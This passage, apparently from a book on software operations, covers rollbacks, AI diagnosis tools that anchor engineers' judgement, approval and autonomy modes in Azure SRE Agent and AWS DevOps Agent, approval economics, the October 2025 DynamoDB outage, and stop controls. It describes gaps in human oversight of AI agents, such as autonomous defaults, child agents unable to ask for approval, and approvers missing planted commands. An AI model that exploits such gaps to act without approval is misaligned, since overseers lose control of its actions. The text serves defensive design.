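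DORA observed in 2019 that serious incidents often come from interactions between parts that each seem to be working normally. A team can't wait for every such combination to occur during a release, but it can create some deliberately. Microsoft could have tested the fix on its newest servers with Teams' traffic added and some servers missing. The shop could have made a practice payment service respond slowly while the first 5 percent of customers used the real one. People who know how the system has failed before are well suited to choose these tests.

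### What a rollback cannot undo

Even a successful rollback can take time. In February 2026, a faulty configuration change disrupted access to Google's Gemini models. An automated alert reached engineers 17 minutes after the trouble began, and they rolled back the change and added capacity. Service returned after 1 hour and 58 minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026). Restoring the old configuration fixed later requests but not those that had already failed.

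Some changes leave effects that remain after the old version returns:

| Change | What a rollback restores | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Payment code that charges twice | The old code for later payments | Charges already made |
| A new column in the orders table | The old code, if it can ignore the column | The column and its data |
| A deleted column | The old code, which may now fail without the column | The missing data |
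| A mistaken email to customers | The old text for later emails | Emails already sent |

Changes to a database's structure, called migrations, need particular care. The shop's retry counter is probably easy to reverse, because old code can often ignore an extra column. If the migration had instead replaced the payment status column with one in a different format, the old code might not have been able to read new orders. If the shop then restored a midnight backup at six in the evening, it would lose 18 hours of orders unless it had another record of them.

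Releasing a change in stages reduces some irreversible harm. Suppose 0.1 percent of payments time out after the customer is charged, and the new code then charges the customer again. A day with the new code serving 5 percent of customers would produce about four double charges, compared with 86 if it served everyone. But staging doesn't limit damage to something that all customers share, such as the orders table, which a single request can delete even if the agent's code serves only 5 percent of customers.

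The shop can delete a database column more safely by splitting the work into two releases. The first stops using the column but leaves it in the database, so a rollback still works. Weeks later, a person checks that nothing reads the column and that the team can restore a backup, then approves the deletion as a separate change. The backup check is easy to neglect. In DORA's 2019 survey, only 40 percent of respondents reported testing recovery from a disaster on live infrastructure at least once a year.

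An agent's plan should therefore identify any step that deletes data, makes a payment or sends a message outside the company, so that a person can decide whether to run it. When the shop emails every customer, it can send the first 500 emails and wait for complaints before sending the rest, but someone should read the text before any go out.

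## Diagnosing an incident with an AI tool

When a fault gets through a staged release, as the shop's retry code did, someone has to diagnose it while customers wait. An AIOps tool can do much of that work before the on-call engineer opens a laptop. She can still reject the tool's diagnosis, but she has to judge it largely from evidence the tool selected, and having read the diagnosis, she may struggle to think of another explanation.

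### From alerts to a one-line diagnosis

On Friday evening Ruth saw only a graph of busy workers, a one-line diagnosis and a proposed repair. Suppose, for illustration, that the shop's tool reached that diagnosis in four steps.

The tool first groups the alerts. The shop's services send 60 in four minutes, and the tool combines those that arrive close together from services that depend on one another, so Ruth gets one incident instead of 60 messages. A warning that the payment company was responding slowly came 12 minutes before the rest, so the tool files it separately as a minor problem. Ruth can open the full list, sort it by time and find that warning at the top, but only if the tool keeps every alert instead of deleting those that look like noise.

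The tool then retrieves logs and recent changes. The services write about two million log lines an hour, too many for a language model to read at once, so the tool searches for errors and reads 500 lines. Checkout logs a payment's first three attempts as routine events and logs an error only if the fourth fails, so the search misses most of the repeated attempts. The tool also lists changes from the past 24 hours, but this list omits the retry code, which reached all customers on Thursday afternoon, a few hours before that period began. Unlike events that the services never recorded, both clues still exist in the logs and release history, but Ruth can recover them only if she already suspects something and knows where to search.

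Next, a model proposes and ranks causes: too few workers, an overloaded database, and a slow payment company. The ranking presents these as alternatives, although the slow payment company helped cause the worker shortage. The retries aren't on the list because nothing the tool retrieved pointed to them. Ruth can ask for lower-ranked causes if the tool keeps them, but she has to think of the missing one herself. The tool may also show 82 percent confidence beside the top cause. If only 60 of 100 past diagnoses with that score were right, she should treat it as 60 percent.

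Finally, the tool shortens all this to one sentence, "Checkout has run out of workers," which leaves out the other causes and the order of events. Ruth can find them quickly if the sentence links to its evidence.

If each of the four steps has a 90% chance of preserving the decisive clue, the clue survives all of them about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). A summary can read just as clearly when the clue is missing.

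In the essay on his blog, My bad opinions, Hebert points out that an AIOps tool with access only to alerts, measurements and perhaps code will rarely suggest improvements to how a team works. He also expects a tool built to find a root cause to have the assumption that there is one built into its design. Friday's outage had several causes. One was a plan that nobody who knew the servers had read, and no log would have recorded that.

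### Hebert's five questions

Hebert proposes five questions about how strongly a tool directs its users:

- Does it help them look at the world?
- Does it tell them where to look?
- Does it force them to look at one thing in particular?
- Does it tell them what to do?
- Does it force them to do it?

He worries that a tool can change from a source of information and options into a source of assertions and constraints. Its users then deal with the world through the tool and take on its limits. For three common parts of an AIOps tool, which role each one plays depends on how a team sets it up.

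| | Alert filter | Ranked list of causes | Written summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people look | Yes, if the full list stays available | Yes, if each cause comes with evidence | Yes, for someone who has just joined |
| Tells them where to look | Yes, by marking some alerts as urgent | Yes, towards the top cause | Yes, towards whatever it mentions |
| Forces them to look there | Yes, if it deletes other alerts | Only if it hides other data | Only if it replaces other screens |
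| Tells them what to do | Rarely | Often, because a cause suggests a repair | If it includes a recommendation |
| Forces them to do it | No | Only if a repair follows automatically | Only if a repair follows automatically |

The filter may limit Ruth the most of the three, although it looks the most modest. She can't question the deletion of an alert she doesn't know existed. She can question a diagnosis or the ranked list, which directs her more openly.

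The shop's tool could have given Ruth much more freedom on Friday by showing the earliest alerts, recent changes and payment traffic beside its diagnosis.

Hebert doesn't say how much direction is too much, and some is welcome. An engineer asleep at three in the morning, for example, wants a tool to alert her when checkout stops working. The questions also don't cover when a tool should give direction. A list of possible causes may help Ruth test an idea she already has, but if she sees it before she has one, it may stop her from forming her own.

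### Early suggestions and airline pilots

Designers of advisory software have long known that it can be brittle, meaning it fails in situations they didn't anticipate. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, call a person in the loop the typical "safety valve". The person is supposed to notice the failure and apply their own expertise. An experiment by the same researchers suggests that the software's advice can make it harder for the person to do so.

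Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather. The pilots had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. The researchers randomly assigned ten to each of three versions of a planning program:

- In the drawing version, pilots drew routes from one navigation point to the next, and the computer calculated fuel, arrival time and altitudes.
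- In the request version, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem, before the pilot had asked for one.

Each group had ten pilots, and every pilot worked through the same four cases. The table gives the clearest results from three of those cases.

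| Case and choice | Drawing | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: took the computer's reasonable route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: took a slower route into headwinds | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 3: took the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In the first case, all 30 pilots flew north of a storm, but six of the ten in the drawing group stayed further away from it than the computer's route did. To draw a route, they had to enlarge the map at the point where they could turn towards their destination, and there they saw how close the turn would take them to the storm and considered that the forecast might be wrong. Most of the others looked at a finished route on a national map and concluded that it was fine. Both routes were acceptable, so the suggestion did no harm here, but it removed the step that had made pilots think about uncertainty.

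The computer did better in the second case. Four pilots who drew their own routes chose one that took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel. Three in the drawing group never looked at the wind map. People working alone don't always check everything, and an engineer without an AIOps tool could likewise spend an outage reading the wrong service's logs.

The third case tested whether pilots would reject a poor recommendation. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and recommended a route between two severe storms. Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group accepted it, compared with one in the drawing group. This result matters most for outages but is also the least certain. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for it. Applying the chi-square test they used for the other cases gives a p-value of about 0.30, so differences this large would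 often appear by chance even if the version used made no difference.

Some pilots accepted the computer's poor route only after examining alternatives. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five in the drawing group and three in the request group. Several drew a western route, found turbulence near the end and rejected it for that reason alone. They then chose the computer's route without considering how the storms beside it might develop. One said afterward that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

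An engineer can make the same mistake while appearing to check the tool carefully. Suppose Ruth suspects the payment company but drops the idea when she sees that some payments are succeeding. She then accepts the shortage of workers because it is the only explanation left, although she has tested it less thoroughly. She would do better to ask what each explanation leaves unexplained. A shortage of workers, for example, doesn't explain why each card payment is taking four times as long.

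Drawing routes didn't guarantee a good choice either. One pilot, working unaided, reached the same poor route by choosing the best next point at each step without comparing whole routes. Another pilot's route avoided the storms but used 24 percent more fuel than the more reasonable western route.

Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer could show its best route of each kind, such as one north of a storm and one south, so pilots would have to look at the data to choose. They warn that pilots might still fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one. The shop's tool could likewise offer one cause inside checkout, one at an outside company and one in a recent change, without ranking them. Ruth would then at least have seen the payment company and the retry code as possible causes.

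### Software that critiques a person's diagnosis

Software can also give feedback only once the person has started work. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested this with medical technologists identifying antibodies in blood. One group used a program that monitored their reasoning for errors and gave feedback as they worked, and the other worked without it. Across four cases, the group with the program made significantly fewer misdiagnoses (p < 0.000005).

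On one case, the program's knowledge was not fully adequate. People who used the program still tended to do better on that case, but this was only a trend, so the study supports critiquing much more strongly when the software is competent than when it isn't. The researchers' explanation is that people who do the task themselves have a basis for judging the computer's comments.

Comparing critiquing with no help can't show that critiquing is better than giving an answer. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports a closer comparison, from a pilot study of 32 certified technologists. In one design, the computer completed parts of the analysis on request, and in the other, it critiqued analysis the technologists did themselves. The first design led to 29 percent more errors. This is a relative increase, so it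 could mean a few extra errors or many, depending on how common errors were with critiquing.

The difference arose even though technologists received the computer's work only when they asked for it. So letting Ruth decide when to ask for a diagnosis may not be enough if she then leaves the analysis to the tool.

During an outage, the tool could critique a note from the person investigating. For example, Ruth writes that checkout is short of workers because Friday is busy. The tool checks this against the traffic data and reports that the number of customers is normal but each card payment is holding a worker for 40 seconds. This is useful even if the tool has no information about the retries, because Ruth's explanation doesn't account for the slow payments, which gives her a reason to keep looking. But the tool needs the payment timings to do this. If it has only the 500 log lines from before,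 its critique may support her explanation.

The tool can comment only on reasoning that leaves a trace. Ruth may not want to write notes during an outage, so the tool would have to infer her theory from the graphs she opens, the searches she runs and the messages she sends, and it could easily infer the wrong one. Hebert also warns that alerts demanding attention make people less effective unless they concern the most important thing at that moment. Interrupting Ruth over a misspelled service name could do more harm than good, so the tool should raise only facts that could change the diagnosis.

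### What changes when minutes count

These experiments are useful because they tested professionals on realistic tasks from their own fields, unlike much laboratory research on automation. But neither group was repairing software, and there are three reasons to be careful about applying the results to outages.

Unlike a pilot choosing a route, an engineer diagnosing an outage has to work out what has happened before deciding what to do. The blood study is closer to this task, although a failing service keeps changing during the analysis and a blood sample doesn't.

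The pilots also had only one three-hour session, about half of it training, to get used to the program. An engineer who has used a tool for months may know which kinds of outages it gets wrong, though she may also have grown complacent.

The most obvious difference is delay. When checkout is down, ten customers a second fail to pay by card. If Ruth spends five minutes forming her own view first, 3,000 card payments may fail in that time. That delay is hard to justify if the tool was right, but worthwhile if it saves an hour spent on the wrong cause. Layton and colleagues acknowledge that struggling to find a solution without help can use up time when time is critical. A team therefore can't decide from error rates alone whether the engineer should form a view before seeing the tool's.

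### Machine first, person first or parallel

When the tool goes first, Ruth reads its diagnosis and then checks it. When Ruth goes first, she completes her own diagnosis and the tool critiques it. In a parallel investigation, both start at once, and Ruth records a brief view before seeing the tool's diagnosis.

The best order depends on how often the tool is wrong and how long a wrong diagnosis misleads Ruth. Suppose that she can check a correct diagnosis in 5 minutes, but takes an hour to find the true cause after a wrong one. Working alone and then considering the tool's objections takes 25 minutes. In a parallel investigation, she spends 5 minutes forming her own view. She then needs another 5 minutes to check a correct diagnosis, but only another 25 to find the true cause after a wrong one, because she already has an alternative to pursue. These numbers are illustrative.

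| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Average if wrong 1 time in 5 | Average if wrong 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine first | 5 min | 60 min | 16 min | 7.75 min |
| Person first | 25 min | 25 min | 25 min | 25 min |
| Parallel | 10 min | 30 min | 14 min | 11 min |

The parallel investigation is faster on average than machine first when the tool is wrong more than about one time in seven. This estimate depends mostly on the assumption that five minutes of independent thought halves the time she loses to a wrong diagnosis. The experiments make it plausible that early thinking helps, but they didn't measure how many minutes it saves in an outage. If it saves none, the parallel investigation is five minutes slower.

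The averages also don't show the worst case. A shop that can survive many 10-minute outages but not a one-hour outage might choose the parallel arrangement even with an accurate tool. A team whose internal report can be an hour late without much harm might choose machine first even with a mediocre tool.

Parallel investigation also makes agreement informative. Suppose the tool finds the right cause in 8 outages out of 10 and Ruth in 7, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 56 percent of outages (0.8 × 0.7) and both are wrong in 6 percent (0.2 × 0.3). Even if they always gave the same answer when both were wrong, an answer they agreed on would be right 90 percent of the time (56 / 62). In the other 38 percent of outages, only one of them is right. The tool is right in only 63 percent of those (24 / 38), so a disagreement is a good reason to call a second engineer.

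Mistakes are rarely that independent. If Ruth and the tool both start from the graph of busy workers, both may wrongly identify the workers as the cause. Her screen should first show raw evidence, including payment traffic and recent changes. The shop should also check the message that wakes her. If it reads "Checkout out of workers", she gets the tool's diagnosis before she opens her laptop, and her investigation is no longer independent.

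One practical procedure is for the tool to start at the first alert but hide its answer for up to five minutes. The on-call engineer writes one line stating the suspected cause and what she would expect to find if it were true, and the tool then shows its diagnosis. If she has no idea what is wrong, she can open the diagnosis at once, because she has no view yet for it to influence. When two engineers are on call, one can read the diagnosis immediately while the other investigates without it. This gives them an independent view with almost no delay, but it takes a second person's time.

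Having a person diagnose an incident before the AI tool does is hard to justify on speed alone, but it suits drills and faults that aren't yet hurting customers. Hebert cites research in which people who had studied with language models tended to do worse on tests taken without them than people who had never used them, unless the prompts were successfully designed to help people learn.

Turning to the AI tool first in every outage carries another risk. Hebert compares a tool that does all of one kind of work to the "hero" on some teams, the one person who understands everything and whom the team has to wait for in every emergency. If the tool stops working, the team has no practical substitute.

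### What a diagnosis score leaves out

A team choosing between these arrangements needs to know how often the tool is right, but a reported accuracy may not measure that. Hebert gives the example of AI systems that diagnose patients from a chart. Someone else has usually made most of the relevant observations, so a good score doesn't show that the system could do the whole job. A test that gives an AIOps tool a folder of relevant logs has the same weakness, because finding those logs is much of the work in an outage.

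The scoring rule matters as well. Friday's diagnosis would get a different result under each of these:

| What counts as correct | Result for "Checkout has run out of workers" |
|---|---|
| It names the service where customers notice the failure | Correct |
| It is a true statement about the outage | Correct |
| It names the fault that the team has to correct | Wrong |
| It leads the engineer to a repair that works | Wrong |

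A supplier could honestly report either 100 percent or zero accuracy for this outage, depending on the scoring rule. Anyone reading such a figure should ask which rule the supplier used, and whether the tool could list several causes and be marked correct if any of them was right. Three guesses are more likely than one to include the cause, but Ruth still has to work out which guess is right.

Claims of faster recovery can also mislead because a tool can lower the average recovery time just by recording more minor faults. Suppose the shop has 10 hour-long outages a year, then buys a tool that also opens incidents for 10 minor faults, each lasting 20 minutes, which nobody used to record. The average falls from 60 minutes to 40 (800 / 20), although every serious outage lasts as long as before. A fair comparison would use the same kinds of outages before and after, or randomly switch the tool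 on for some outages and off for others.

The shop could also replay its own past outages, but it would have to give the tool only the data available at the time, without later reports that name the cause. This would measure the tool alone. To learn which order works best, the shop would also have to include engineers who hadn't handled those outages and record their conclusions before and after they saw the tool's answer.

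### Automatic incident summaries

A diagnosis tool can also write the account of an outage, either during the outage or for a later report. Hebert dislikes automatic incident summaries because they may stop people from piecing together what happened. He gives this as a preference, not a research finding, but it fits the experience of the pilots who drew their own routes. Drawing the routes led them to look at details that others could skip when given a finished answer.

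Suppose the team fixes Friday's outage by switching off the retries, but the tool's summary attributes the outage to too few checkout workers. A manager might read the summary, approve a budget for more workers and close the matter. If Ruth had to write the summary herself, she would need to explain why switching off the retries helped if the problem was too few workers. She would probably discover that the shop had never compared the length of the new attempts with its capacity.

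The case for summaries is strongest during the outage. If eight people join one after another and Ruth spends three minutes briefing each, she loses 24 minutes that she could have spent on the problem. Customer service needs to know whether card payments work, and an engineer who takes over at midnight needs to know what others have already tried. A person writing under pressure forgets things, while software can accurately copy the time of every alert and command.

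Everyone who reads a summary that names the workers as the cause will start with the same theory. A safer live summary would give the times, the effect on customers and the actions taken, and list suspected causes separately, with the evidence for and against each. The engineer coordinating the response could also ask one experienced person joining the incident to look at the raw data before reading the summary.

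For the report afterward, Hebert prefers tools that review summaries people have written, remind them of items they may have forgotten and flag language that suggests bias or an oversimplified view. This is close to what the blood analysis program did for technologists. If Ruth's draft dated the outage from the first checkout error, the tool could flag that payments had slowed 12 minutes earlier. If she blamed only the payment company, it could prompt her to explain why the previous slowdown hadn't stopped checkout.

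## Approving, automating or stopping repairs during an incident

On Friday the shop's tool gave Ruth two minutes to cancel its plan to double the workers. If it had waited for her approval instead, a slow answer would have prolonged the outage, but the extra workers would not have added to the payment company's load until she approved them. A team with a repair tool has to weigh the risk of a late repair against the risk of a wrong one, and the balance varies by kind of repair.

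### Four ways to divide the work

A tool can advise a person who then makes the repair, make a repair once a person approves it, run repairs that the team approved in advance as runbooks, or make any repair without approval.

| Arrangement | What triggers the repair | What the person sees | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool advises | A person runs it | The diagnosis, its evidence and suggested steps | None | The outage continues |
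| It acts after approval | A person approves it | The same, plus the exact command | However long the request stays open | The outage continues, or the request goes to someone else |
| It runs approved runbooks | Conditions written in the runbook | The runbook beforehand and a notice when it runs | Until the next step takes effect | The repair goes ahead |
| It repairs freely | The tool's own diagnosis | Usually a report afterward | Until the command takes effect | The repair goes ahead |

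The last row describes the shop's tool. Its two-minute delay put Ruth on the loop, not in it.

A runbook lets people make the decision on an ordinary working day. Under the shop's runbook, the tool could turn off payment retries if card payments take more than eight seconds for three minutes, then call an engineer if the number of busy workers doesn't fall below 150. Ruth and a colleague who manages the servers could spend an hour on this, but they would be approving it for the system as it was that day. A runbook that doubles the workers may have been safe until the new retry code arrived, so someone should reread checkout's runbooks when checkout changes.

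### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent diagnoses and repairs services on the company's Azure cloud. In Review mode, it proposes a change to the infrastructure and waits for someone to click Approve or Deny. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports it afterward. In ReadOnly mode, it only monitors. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and Autonomous for test systems and routine reports.

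The default settings don't fully match this advice. The agent as a whole starts in Review mode, but each incident response plan has its own setting, which defaults to Autonomous. A team that overlooks this setting when writing a production plan could end up with an agent that makes repairs without approval. New agents have read-only access, so the risk begins when someone grants permission to make changes.

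Microsoft illustrates Review mode with an alert about high memory use at 3:47 a.m. The agent acknowledges the alert, then finds that memory use is at 94 percent and has been rising for two hours, with no recent release. It also finds a record that a restart solved a similar problem in January. It posts this evidence and proposes restarting the service. Once someone approves, it restarts the service and confirms that memory use has fallen to 42 percent.

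The evidence is relevant, but all of it comes from the agent. An engineer might also ask why memory has filled up again since January. Restarting could still be the right choice at that hour, and the engineer could look for the cause in the morning.

Reaching the engineer may be harder than informing her. In Microsoft's example she is asleep, and the agent has already acknowledged the alert. Acknowledging an alert normally stops a paging service from calling anyone else, so the proposal could sit unread while customers wait. Microsoft's page on these modes gives no time limit for an approval and doesn't describe what happens if nobody responds. A team can find out by leaving a test request unanswered, and should make sure the request wakes someone. Only the agent's administrators can approve, so one of them has to be on call.

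The Approve button covers only changes to Azure infrastructure. Even in Review mode, the agent can send an email or post a message without asking, unless the team adds other rules. Administrators can allow or deny particular tools, or require the agent to ask before using them. The agent can also start a child agent, which can't pause to ask a person. According to Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*, a rule that requires the agent to ask before running a command therefore blocks the child from running it. A rule that applies after the command has run only withholds the output from the child.

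Whatever the mode, the agent never runs delete commands or commands for Azure's store of passwords and keys, and it can't change anything an administrator has locked as read-only.

In October 2025 Microsoft announced that the agent could resolve incidents autonomously by following a team's runbooks, which the team adds to the agent's knowledge base as text files. The agent interprets the text in light of what it has found, so the same symptom may lead to a restart one day and a larger server the next. This weakens advance approval, because the team has approved text rather than a fixed series of commands, though Microsoft presents the flexibility as an advantage over rigid scripts. If a repair should always happen the same way, the team can have the agent trigger an ordinary automated workflow instead.

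Microsoft advises teams to start in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switch the repairs they consistently approve to Autonomous. As with permission prompts, consistent approval doesn't show that anyone checked the repairs. The period may also be too short. Suppose a problem occurs twice a week and the proposed repair is wrong 5 percent of the time. Over four weeks, there is a 66 percent chance (0.95⁸) that all eight repairs will be right. The team would need about 59 repairs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a wrong one. It would learn more by recording whether each repair worked and testing the tool on past outages.

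### AWS DevOps Agent

Amazon's equivalent, AWS DevOps Agent, asks for approval before every repair. An alert, a ticket or a person can start an investigation, in which the agent examines measurements, logs, code changes and release history. According to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, it then proposes a repair plan. AWS describes plans that include the steps, a way to roll back, and success criteria that an approver can check the result against.

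Until August 2026, a person had to carry out the agent's mitigation plan. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the agent's new ability to make changes and quoted AWS's documentation on its limits. An operator must approve every change. The team gives the agent a role that sets its maximum permissions, and after each approval the agent receives temporary credentials for only the approved operation and resources. The agent can perform only operations from a list that AWS maintains.

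Some operations remain off limits even if the role permits them and a person approves. The agent won't delete resources, change the boundaries that restrict its permissions, or pass a role to another service, which could widen its access indirectly. AWS wants people to delete resources themselves, with their own credentials. This protects against a careless click better than a more prominent warning would.

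The role can be broad. AWS supplies a ready-made set of permissions, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), for operator-approved changes. Takayama found that it permits nearly everything except managing accounts, identities and credentials, so a team that uses it relies mainly on the approver and AWS's own restrictions. If the team writes a narrower role, an operation outside it fails even after approval.

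Takayama tried two demonstration faults. In the first, he deleted a rule that let an application reach its database. The agent's plan included adding a rule, but the agent couldn't do that because the action wasn't on the supported list. In the second, the agent asked to add a network route, he approved, and the application recovered. Two demonstrations can't show how often the agent's repairs are right, but the first shows that a team may get a plan its tool can't carry out, so someone has to make the change by hand during the outage.

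According to AWS's *ApprovalAction*, the agent's request stays paused until the approver's decision resumes it. An unanswered request should therefore leave the system unchanged. This is safe if the repair is wrong, but it delays a correct repair when nobody is awake to approve it.

AWS has also published a sample pipeline in which the investigating agent passes its plan to Kiro, the coding agent from the Cost Explorer dispute. Kiro changes the code and opens a pull request, and a person's approval triggers the release. AWS calls this approval "the only human touchpoint". One reviewer would have to judge the diagnosis, the choice of repair and the code, and might check only the code because that is what the pull request shows.

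### When waiting for approval pays

Waiting has a cost that a team can estimate, as does acting on a wrong diagnosis. Approval is worth waiting for when

chance of a wrong repair × share of wrong repairs the person catches × added loss from a wrong repair > outage cost per minute × minutes of delay.

The left side is the average loss that approval prevents. The right side is the loss from delaying a repair for approval, which occurs even when the repair is correct.

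Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of repairs are wrong, the approver catches half of those, the outage costs $1,000 a minute and approval takes 10 minutes. The delay costs $10,000. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the loss from a wrong repair:

| Added loss from a wrong repair | Average loss prevented | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.05 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $500 | $10,000 | Act |
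| $400,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Either |
| $1 million | $25,000 | $10,000 | Wait |

The same tool may therefore restart one server without approval but need approval to switch the shop to a backup database, so a single setting for the whole tool isn't enough.

The approver's skill matters as much as the tool's. When the possible loss is $1 million, waiting for approval is worthwhile only if the approver catches at least one wrong repair in five. Anthropic's testers would have fallen short of that rate, since they refused about one planted command in seven. An engineer who knows the system and sees independent evidence might do much better, so the effort a team puts into the approval screen can change which arrangement is best.

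Approvers also refuse good repairs. If they refuse 10 percent of correct ones and each refusal prolongs the outage by 30 minutes, this adds an average of 0.95 × 0.10 × 30 × $1,000 = $2,850 to the cost of waiting. Waiting is still cheaper when the loss is $1 million, but by a smaller margin.

In the $1 million case, a delay of 25 minutes would cancel out the benefit. But even after 25 minutes of silence, whether the tool should run the repair depends on how much longer an answer will take, because the lost time can't be recovered. If a second engineer can respond within five minutes, calling her is better than acting without approval. If nobody will be available until morning, the repair may be worth the risk. In some outages, the tool can also make a small, reversible change at once and wait before making a drastic one. For example, the shop could turn off retries automatically and ask a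 person before adding servers.

### Why rare large losses make the answer uncertain

A few disasters may account for most of the average loss from a wrong repair. Suppose that 19 wrong repairs in 20 cost $20,000 each and the other costs $19.62 million. The average loss is $1 million, so the team should wait for approval.

A team can easily miss this in its own records. If 20 of 400 repairs were wrong, there is a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) that none of the 20 was a disaster. The team would then estimate the loss at $20,000 and conclude that the tool should act alone. Another team with the same tool and the same risk might see two disasters and estimate the loss at nearly $2 million.

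The share of wrong repairs that people catch can mislead in the same way. An approver who stops half of the ordinary mistakes but none of the disasters prevents an average loss of $475 per repair. An approver who stops every disaster but no ordinary mistakes prevents an average loss of about $49,000 per repair, despite catching far fewer mistakes.

The 5 percent is also unlikely to be constant. A tool that is right about familiar outages may often be wrong about unfamiliar ones, when a wrong repair also tends to do the most damage. The team can ask what the worst outcome of each type of repair would be, even if it has never happened. If a repair could lead to something like losing the orders table, an access limit is again safer than relying on an estimate.

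### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

Automation can cause damage that people have to repair manually, as happened in AWS's Northern Virginia data centres on 19 October 2025. The software was conventional rule-based automation, not a language model. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the failure.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, which translates names into the numerical addresses of servers. One automated component, the Planner, regularly produced a new plan of which servers each name should lead to. Three copies of a second component, the Enactor, independently applied the plans from separate locations, so the work could continue if one copy failed.

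The failure was a race condition, a fault that appears only when separate processes act in an unlucky order. With invented plan numbers, it went like this:

1. The first Enactor picked up plan 100, checked once that it was newer than the plan in use, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner kept producing plans. A second Enactor picked up plan 120 and quickly applied it to every name.
3. The second Enactor began to delete plans much older than its own. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name and replaced plan 120 with plan 100. Its check was by now out of date.
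4. The second Enactor deleted plan 100, which removed every server address from DynamoDB's main name.

New connections to DynamoDB's main DNS name began failing at 11:48 p.m. The Enactors, the programs that apply DNS plans, couldn't repair the record because deleting a plan still in use had left the system in an inconsistent state that blocked them all from applying later plans. Running three Enactors protected AWS against the loss of one, but all three relied on the same damaged records.

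Engineers identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes. By 1:15, temporary fixes had reconnected some internal services and repaired tools the engineers needed for the rest of the recovery. They had restored the DNS information by 2:25, and customers regained access over the next 15 minutes.

EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, then failed to recover by itself. Its management software had lost contact with many of the physical servers and tried to reconnect to all of them at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out, and each one went back into the queue. The shop's retries had a similar effect.

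AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several measures, taking care to avoid further damage. At 4:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting selected management servers, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 the software had regained contact with every physical server. A backlog of network settings then delayed new virtual machines until 10:36, and EC2 fully recovered at 1:50 in the afternoon.

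Meanwhile, other automation made the incident worse. Load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, use health checks to remove broken machines. Some new virtual machines didn't yet have working network settings, so their checks alternately failed and passed. This overloaded the checking system and triggered an automatic failover that took healthy capacity out of service. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers switched the failover off at 9:36 a.m., which resolved the connection errors. They switched it back on at 2:09 p.m.

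AWS also disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. It promised to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove during a failover. Such a limit works without anyone watching. If the shop's tool could restart at most 20 of the 200 workers in 10 minutes, a faulty health check could not take down checkout before an engineer looked.

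Approvals can become outdated, just as the first Enactor's check did. Suppose Ruth approves a restart at 8:00, but the tool is busy and doesn't run it until 8:15, after a colleague has fixed the fault and customers have returned. The restart would then interrupt working payments. Immediately before acting, the tool should check that the conditions under which Ruth approved the restart still hold, and request her approval again if they don't.

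### How often people have to intervene

*Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on how often automation needs help. Courtney Nash, who heads the VOID, a public collection of software incident reports, searched more than 10,000 reports for terms such as "automation", "load balancing", "self-healing" and "retry storm". She found 459 matches and narrowed them to 189.

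Nash used thematic analysis, in which a researcher labels passages of text with codes, groups the codes into broader themes and revises both on repeated reading. Six codes described how automation and people featured in an incident. The AWS outage, which happened a year later, has an example of each:

| Code | Example from the AWS outage |
|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring software found the load balancer problem |
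| Contributing factor | The Enactors emptied DynamoDB's DNS record |
| Hindering remediation | Automatic failover removed healthy capacity |
| Involved in the solution | Management software regained contact with the servers after the restarts |
| Manual intervention | Engineers restored the DNS information |
| Action item | AWS planned a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove |

People had to intervene to resolve 75 percent of the incidents that involved automation. Nash's themes were that automation plays several roles in incidents and can unexpectedly make them worse, and that people remain essential to resolving them. Her slides don't give the number of incidents for each role, so it's unclear from them whether automation hindered repairs more often than it helped.

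Companies rarely publish a report when automation works, so the 75 percent figure doesn't measure how often it fails. AWS, for example, commits to public summaries only for events with broad and significant effects on customers. Suppose automation handles 980 of a company's 1,000 faults alone and people have to help with the other 20. If the company publishes reports on five of the faults that automation handled alone and 15 of those that needed people, people will have intervened in 75 percent of the published incidents but only 2 percent of all faults.

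The reports also vary in detail. Nash (2022) says the collection at that time contained social media posts, status pages and news articles as well as full investigations. A two-line status update may omit an automated repair or the engineer who corrected it, so the study could overstate or understate how often people were needed. The search terms mostly concerned conventional automation, and AI agents may fail in different ways. The study supports the narrower claim that when an incident involving automation is serious enough to report publicly, a person usually has to help end it. A team therefore needs people who can still do so, and they need practice if the tool handles everything else.

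### Stopping the tool

Nash also lists ten requirements for software that works alongside people, from *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004) by Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues. One is that an agent must be directable, so people can change what it is doing. A stop control is the simplest form of direction, but it still needs careful design.

The first decision about a stop control is how much it stops. Ruth may want to cancel one repair, stop the AIOps tool, or freeze everything that can change checkout, including releases and automatic scaling. If she can stop only the AIOps tool, a separate scaling program may continue to add workers. If she can only freeze everything, she may hesitate because that would also stop useful repairs elsewhere.

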